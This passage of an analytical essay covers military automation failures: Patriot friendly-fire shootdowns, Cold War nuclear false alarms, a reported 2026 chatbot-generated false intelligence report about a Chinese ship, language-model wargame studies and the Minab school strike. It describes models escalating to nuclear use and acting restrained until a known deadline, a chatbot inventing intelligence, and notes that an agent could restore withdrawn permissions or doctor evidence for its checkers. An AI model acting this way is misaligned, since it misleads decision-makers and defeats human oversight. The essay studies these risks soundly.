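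Even with a correct clock, the battery at Dhahran might have fired on time and missed, and the soldiers might still have died. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot after the war, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported two to four successful interceptions in 44 attempts. The Army claimed many more. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long dispute that followed.

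### How automatic mode came into use

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer telling him that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a very high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, where there are friendly aircraft and mistakes are much easier to make.

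The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but in 1991 they switched it on because Scuds came too fast for a person to take part in each step. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004) describes near misses with friendly aircraft, but gives neither a date nor a source. In its account, American aircraft tested their radar-jamming equipment as they flew over Patriot batteries. The signals sometimes caused a battery to identify the planes as targets and prepare to fire, and the operators used their veto to stop it.

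Hawley thinks the Army came out of the 1991 war with too much confidence in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about relying on automation in air defence, and he says the officials he spoke to ignored his advice. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Hawley recalls a senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later telling him that the paper had "predicted everything". The paper remained unpublished until 2005, but there was other evidence of the danger before the shootdowns. CBS News found that Patriots had misidentified friendly aircraft in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of them, a battery using simulated missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if the missiles had been real.

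### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

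The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The software followed its specification, but the specification was a poor guide to which objects were dangerous. A poor proxy is one of the causes of misalignment described earlier, although Patriot's program was simple enough for an engineer to read and correct.

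A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the mistake. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's encrypted Mode 4 query, most likely because the plane's IFF system had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted query, Mode 1. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that this had probably made it harder to obtain the codes, and that a fuller view of the air traffic might have helped the crew recognise the plane as friendly.

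The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had trained them more on general threats than on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and nothing on the screen suggested a false alarm. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew.

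### The F-16, the F/A-18 and the ghost tracks

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* gives the date as 24 March, while FlightGlobal and CBS News give 25 March. The pilot apparently took the signal for an Iraqi battery and fired an anti-radiation missile, which hit the radar but injured nobody. A person, rather than an automatic mode, made this potentially fatal mistake, although the Patriot had prompted it. Many allied pilots already feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in an article about the incident on the website Trench Art.

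Patriot crews also had reason to be nervous, because their screens showed missiles that did not exist. These "ghost tracks" appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), and soldiers often had only faulty mobile phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. The computers usually corrected the mistake. But Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a battery, told CBS News that a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

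The likely cause was interference between radars. A radar measures an object's distance by timing how long its own pulse takes to return. According to MIT Technology Review, the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that a battery could pick up pulses sent by another battery nearby. The receiving battery's computer would then miscalculate a real aircraft's distance and place a false object further away. At some combinations of aircraft height and distance between batteries, the false object would appear to fall like a ballistic missile.

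On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The command centre that coordinated the batteries also marked the plane as a missile, and a second battery then reported one too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The reports should have added little confidence, because both batteries had the same design and were tracking the same plane, and their radars may have been interfering with each other.

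After the Tornado's loss, Army commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries from the command centre now gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile flew towards a target that did not exist, and its seeker found White's aircraft instead.

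The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary as saying the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. Hawley was well placed to know, because he led the Army's later work on how Patriot crews had performed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile after launch, when that was still possible. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight, and Central Command said nobody would face discipline.

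### How much control the crews had

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign. It judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets, with eight Iraqi missiles destroyed and probably a ninth. Ding and CBS News count 12 engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft. Hawley counts 11, two of them with friendly aircraft, because he leaves out the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

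The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents partly on Mode 4, which had also worked badly in exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Batteries were also poorly connected to other air defences. Its main objection to Patriot itself was that the system's largely automatic operation suited a massed missile attack, whereas crews in this war faced nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights over 30 days. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

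People already had some control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a spoken order. But the first crew had no information to make them doubt the screen, and the officer in the command centre did not realise what his order would do. Hawley writes that air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody had clearly defined and that in practice could mean little more than having a person at the console. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system".

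Hawley is less hopeful than the board. He agrees that crews needed more training time and harder practice cases, since the Army had mostly drilled them in fixed procedures. But he no longer knows what training would be adequate, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over at short notice. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not lengthen their training much. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

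He also blames the design, because automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what the computer did, short of stopping it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding goes further and argues that better crews would not have greatly reduced the danger, because the IFF problems left them with too little time and information to overrule the system. He notes that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. His argument is convincing for the Tornado but weaker for the F/A-18, because an officer who remembered what automatic mode did could have kept the launchers on standby while he checked.

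Giving people the final decision also does not guarantee a better one. CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, argues that human control over the trigger alone will not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons, and the Tornado case supports the same conclusion for allied aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Any crew can also be poorly prepared. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that an investigation into how the US Navy shot down its own jet again found rushed training and failed equipment.

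### How the shootings stopped

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. The units did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

Like the order to keep launchers on standby, this worked without anyone having to find the cause of the ghost tracks first. It was also harder to undo by accident, since one officer's misunderstood order was no longer enough. Both measures were possible because Patriot depended on people to ready its launchers, and its software could not restore a permission they had withdrawn. An AI agent with access to its own permissions might be able to restore them, so taking away its authority would work only if the agent could not reverse the change.

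The Air Force's rule was risky because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more Iraqi missiles came. If one had, a battery waiting for permission could have failed to fire even with an accurate clock, just as the Dhahran battery failed to fire because of its clock error.

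## Computer false alarms that could have started a war, 1979 to 2026

A false target on a Patriot screen could lead to a few deaths. During the Cold War, the computers used to detect nuclear attack also produced false targets, and the people reading them had minutes to decide whether a nuclear war had begun. Historians have documented three such alarms in detail, from 1979, 1980 and 1983. A fourth false alarm, in spring 2026, began with an analyst using an AI chatbot and concerned a single Chinese ship.

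The American warning system of 1979 used satellites to detect the heat of missile launches and ground radars to track missiles in flight. Both reported to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed a summary to the Pentagon, to a backup command centre and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take only ten minutes.

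### Training data in the live system, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the screens in all these command centres showed a Soviet missile attack. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Scott Sagan describes the response in *The Limits of Safety*. NORAD put its interceptors on alert, and at least ten fighters took off. Land-based missile crews received a preliminary warning. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without President Jimmy Carter aboard.

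The alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers ended it by contacting the satellite and radar sites directly, and none of the sites had detected a missile. Comparing screens between command centres would not have exposed the error, because all the screens displayed the output of the same computers. In 2003, two Patriot batteries reported the same F/A-18 as a missile, and their agreement was equally worthless as confirmation.

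NORAD was testing software on computers connected to the live system because it had nowhere else to test it. Early public accounts blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the Defense Department later admitted that it could not reproduce exactly how the test data had reached the live system. Ding treats this as a normal accident, but his own lifecycle theory also fits it well. In 1981 the General Accounting Office found that NORAD had to use standard computers bought for the whole military that were poorly suited to missile warning. The Air Force then built a separate test centre, which it could have done before the alarm.

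Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on the Soviet Union, learned afterwards that such alarms were fairly common. In a memo that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later published, he wrote of "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

### A faulty chip, June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The duty officers ordered bomber crews to their aircraft, and the crews started their engines. The airborne command post for US forces in the Pacific took off from Hawaii.

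The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a device that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To show that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent its command centres messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The system did not compare outgoing messages with what the warning computers had found, so it did not catch the false numbers before sending them.

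This time the screens did not match. Strategic Air Command's showed missiles from submarines, then none, then missiles from land, while the Pentagon's showed something different again. NORAD's officers saw no sign of an attack on their own displays or from the sensors. The mismatch made the alarm easier to dismiss. It occurred because the chip corrupted NORAD's summaries as they went out. In 1979, the false data had entered before NORAD sent its summary, so every screen showed the same attack.

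Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The hour and the repeated twos in the missile counts fit the June 1980 false alarm better than the November 1979 one, which came during the working day, although popular accounts often give the November date.

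NORAD left the equipment running, hoping the fault would recur, and it did on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time technicians traced the faulty chip. NORAD then changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack, and added checks on what it sent. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate, reported that lesser alarms were common. In the 18 months to June 1980, 147 were serious enough for officers to formally assess whether an attack was under way, though nearly all ended at that first assessment.

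### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union put its own Oko warning satellites into service in 1982. They watched American missile fields from a low angle, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would show against the black of space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellites' control centre near Moscow when the system reported one launch from the United States, with the highest level of confidence. It then reported four more.

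That night the sun, a satellite and high clouds over the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds into the satellite's sensor and looked like missile exhaust. Each part of the computer's check worked as designed. Engineers later had the system compare its readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, where the same clouds would appear from another angle.

Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the Soviet leadership feared a surprise attack. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. (Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert them, but in Petrov's own account he did call.) He later explained that a real attack would have begun with hundreds of missiles instead of five, that he did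 not fully trust such a new system, and that operators watching the satellite's optical picture could not see a missile. He also said he had not been sure.

Ground radar provided an independent check, but only after Petrov had reported a false alarm. The radars could not see over the horizon, so it took several minutes to confirm that no missiles were coming. No public account describes Soviet missile crews preparing to launch. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone, because their procedures also required other evidence. If Podvig is right, Petrov stopped a dangerous alarm early, but he was not the last safeguard against a nuclear war.

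### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The 2026 alarm came from an intelligence report rather than a missile warning. During the war with Iran that spring, a false report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

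Almost everything else comes from four anonymous people who told CNN they knew about the episode. They agreed that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One of the four called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

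*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more of CNN's account of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's elite units, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot apparently combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format that readers associated with checked work.

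The operation stopped when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. This independent check resembled the one in 1979, because people examined what the summary was based on instead of relying on it. Accounts differ on who did this. Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials, while The Jerusalem Post says the Special Operations Command analyst discovered the problem. The Jerusalem Post may have misread CNN, since the other two accounts identify that analyst as the person who used the chatbot.

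Many of the facts needed to assess the failure are still missing. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and did not say where it was going. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot or published the analyst's questions. The chatbot might have invented the components, misread a real entry in the manifest, or drawn a bad conclusion from misleading intercepted messages. It is also unclear whether the analyst checked the answer, whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, or what made officials suspicious. Keating also notes that it is not known exactly how AI was used or how the error was discovered. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

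Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The letter adds political weight to CNN's report but no new evidence, because it relies on that report.

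The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993, before it had chatbots, US intelligence made the same kind of mistake when it wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship, and it waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case shows that a false accusation against a Chinese ship can end in humiliation instead of war, though an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a negotiated inspection.

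### From a false alarm to a war

A false alarm causes a war only if several other things also go wrong. For a missile warning, the yearly rate of war by this route is a product:

rate of war = rate of serious false alarms × P(crisis) × P(not exposed in time) × P(launch)

Each probability is conditional on the events before it. P(crisis) is the chance that a given false alarm comes during a serious international crisis. P(not exposed in time) is the chance that, in such a crisis, nobody finds the error before leaders must decide. P(launch) is the chance that leaders order a nuclear attack, given that they are in a crisis and still believe the alarm. The formula leaves out alarms in calm periods, when leaders would be much more likely to suspect a fault.

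The figures below are made up for illustration, although two serious false alarms a year is close to the American record around 1980.

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an alarm comes during a crisis | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that nobody exposes it in time | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that leaders then launch | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rate of war per year | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.006 (about 1 in 170) |
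| Chance of at least one war in 50 years | 2.5% | 26% |

In the lower case, the annual risk of war is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰, or about 2.5 percent. The higher case has the same number of alarms and crises, but officers and leaders under pressure make worse decisions, so the annual risk is 12 times as great.

The word "conditional" matters because someone who based the formula on how often officers catch false alarms on quiet days could badly underestimate the danger. The steps also tend to fail together. In a crisis, leaders have less time to check a warning and more reason to believe it.

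The 2026 alarm would need more steps than a false missile warning to cause a nuclear war: American forces would have to board the ship, the boarding lead to fighting, the fighting spread, and one side use nuclear weapons. Each step gives people another chance to stop, and most would take hours or days. A single false intelligence report is therefore probably much less likely to end in nuclear war than a false missile warning. But any analyst with a chatbot can produce a false report, while only a few installations can produce a missile warning. If false reports became common enough, the lower risk from each one could still add up.

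### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a much more detailed version of this calculation in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They define an inadvertent nuclear war as one in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used the American record of false alarms from the late 1970s and early 1980s and estimated how often crises occur. Their central estimate for the chance of such a war was about 1 percent a year, but the 90 percent interval ran from roughly 0.02 percent to 7 percent.

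More historical research would narrow that range only a little. No leader has launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, so the probability that one would has to be estimated mostly by judgement. The alarm data also come from old American equipment, and much less is public about Russian alarms or about any country's alarms since the 1980s.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, multiplied probabilities in a similar way in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), but started from crises instead of alarms. He put the chance of another confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis at about 2 percent a year. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that it would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for that use growing into full-scale war. The resulting chance of full-scale war is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. This overlaps with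 the estimate by Barrett and his colleagues, but only weakly confirms it, because Hellman included deliberate escalation and both calculations depend heavily on guesses about how leaders would behave.

Keating calls the ship incident an "AI-enabled existential risk scenario", but a nuclear war would be existential only if nobody survived or the survivors could never recover. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if Xia's estimate is right, billions of people would survive, and some regions, such as Australia and New Zealand, might still be able to feed themselves.

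Forecasters also consider a nuclear catastrophe much more likely than extinction. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament published in 2023, the median specialist on nuclear risk gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Nobody can test such forecasts against past cases, and they cover extinction but not a permanent collapse. Still, both groups thought that a nuclear catastrophe would very probably leave survivors. An alarm like the one in 1979 is therefore clear evidence that a computer error could lead to a catastrophe, but only indirect evidence that it could lead to an existential one.

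### Language models in simulated crises

The 2026 chatbot misinformed a person, who then acted. Several researchers have studied a different danger by having language models choose a country's actions in a crisis.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues carried out an early experiment of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of the same model each played a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for a peaceful gesture to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up the scores.

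All five models in the experiment tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and they often built up arms even when the game had started peacefully. Nuclear strikes were rare, and were most common with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The other models were GPT-3.5, the standard GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). These models are several generations old, so the experiment is mainly useful as history.

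Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

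In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which targets an enemy's homeland. Three games ended in full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model ever chose to surrender or make a concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, its opponent backed down only 18 percent of the time.

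Time limits changed the results a great deal. Without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game. When it knew which turn would be the last, it won 75 percent of its games, often by escalating sharply near the end. A tester who had seen only the games without a time limit would have thought the model restrained. This may be the most useful result for safety work, because it does not depend on whether the overall rate of nuclear use is realistic.

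That rate probably isn't realistic. Nobody dies in a game, and a model trained on thousands of war games and thrillers may be continuing a familiar story in which nuclear weapons appear. Payne's games also had winners, so a side that was losing near a deadline had little to gain by holding back. There were only 21 games, and no people played them for comparison. People don't always behave in games as they would in a real crisis either, but Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that the officials and officers who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

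In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The experts and models responded fairly similarly overall, but the models differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive. Telling a model that all of its players were strict pacifists, or that they were all aggressive sociopaths, made little difference. This suggests that instructing a model to play a cautious adviser may not be enough to make it cautious.

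In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, tested seven AI models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. So an army's choice of supplier could affect the advice its commanders receive, even if no one chose a more aggressive policy.

These experiments have little bearing on the ship incident, since no government is known to let a language model decide whether to board a ship or launch a missile. They matter more if commanders begin asking models for options. A president with ten minutes to decide might take a tactical nuclear strike more seriously if software listed it as a normal next step. No experiment has measured how much such advice would influence a real leader.

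### What a human in the loop can and cannot do

Governments usually respond to these dangers by keeping a "human in the loop", so that a person has to approve a decision before a machine can carry it out. The United States and China adopted a version of this for nuclear weapons when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

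The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, which would be very dangerous. However, it has no means of verification and covers only the final decision. A leader who launched because of a false warning would still comply with the statement, because the leader would be in full control of the weapons. In all four false alarms, people made every decision about whether to use force.

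Petrov's case is the standard example of why a person should decide, and it does support the idea. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he could compare the warning with his clear idea of what a real attack would look like. He was also willing to tell his superiors that their new computer was wrong. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that another officer on duty that night might have reported an attack. Having a person in his position therefore did not guarantee the decision he made. If the missiles had been real, that decision would have deprived the Soviet leadership of several minutes of warning.

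The analyst in 2026 was also in the loop, but made the error more dangerous. The chatbot's answer became a military report only because the analyst accepted it and, by CNN's account, had AI rewrite it in an official format. Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but it depends on whether there were signs of a mistake to overlook, and nobody outside the military knows what the analyst saw.

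Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer and one of Rivera's co-authors, runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". Petrov knew which satellites his warning came from, but a chatbot can give a fluent answer without showing which parts came from a document and which it added.

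Human judgement failed at first in 2026, but other people caught the mistake later. Unlike the analyst's first readers, the officials who stopped the operation looked at the underlying intelligence, and they had time to do so because boarding parties can wait and aircraft can turn back. In 1979 and 1980, officers could likewise check with the sensor sites before anyone had done anything irreversible. A person who sees only the machine's conclusion, or who cannot stop the action once it has begun, can do much less to correct a mistake.

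This suggests requirements more specific than keeping a human in the loop. Intelligence reports could identify which claims came from a language model and link each one to its source. Before any use of force, someone who has not seen the model's answer could check the original documents. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, the American military has no single standard for verifying information from AI, and its organisations use different tools and safety procedures. Such checks would take time, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the military faster. The checks might also fail against a much more capable system that tried to deceive its users, because it could choose or alter the evidence they check.

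Donald Trump and Xi have since agreed to something broader than the 2024 statement, at least by the American account. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second version is much narrower, because it might not cover an analyst's report, which the first would. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The plan to board the Chinese ship would have satisfied both versions, because people were involved throughout.

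*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that at the same summit the three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and no limits on weapons. An agreement from September may be more useful in a case like the ship's. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries will set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. American officers could then ask Beijing about a ship before boarding it, but they might not believe the answer. In 1993 China said truthfully that the Yinhe was not carrying the chemicals, and the United States still insisted on the search.

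## The Minab school strike of 2026 and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records reportedly still listed it as an IRGC facility. The US military failed to catch this error, which was much older than the false intelligence about the Chinese ship that officials found in the same war before anyone boarded it.

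O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software. A person apparently approved the strike on the school. The case therefore bears on how well human approval works as a safeguard when people must approve so many targets.

### Two missiles and several death tolls

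That morning the school's staff heard that war had begun and started phoning parents, asking them to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, collected the survivors' accounts. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class said the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room too.

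A fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, found that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted at least eight, and Amnesty International found direct hits on the school and 12 other structures. So many precise hits make it unlikely that a missile meant for the base went astray.

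Hours after the strike, Iran's state broadcaster put the death toll at 40. State media later gave a figure of 168, and in May Stewart and Zengerle (2026) were still citing Iranian officials for a figure above 175. By then the Minab prosecutor had lowered the official count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars checked the names against independent sources and by October had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. Keaten (2026), in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, gives a combined toll of at least 178 for Minab and a second strike that killed 22, so the UN mission's total for Minab seems to be 156, the same as the prosecutor's count and one below Airwars's.

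### Official statements and the unpublished inquiry

The US government has said little in public. In May, a US admiral said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. By June, according to Airwars, the government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. That month, President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

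The UN mission disagreed with that description. It called the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the school was less than 100 yards from the base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, citing people involved in the inquiry, and Chennamkulath (2026) summarises it in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the wall, the separate entrances and the playground, but nobody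 had put the changes into the main database used for targeting. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may be one reason the record was so old.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated advice to recheck old intelligence. If so, the military knew its records were unreliable, even if nobody knew this one was wrong.

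The UN mission gave another reason for the strike. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be compatible with the leaks, because someone who did not know the building was a school would more readily believe a report of a commander at an "IRGC facility". But the leaked accounts that blame the old record do not mention a commander, and only the full inquiry could show which error came first.

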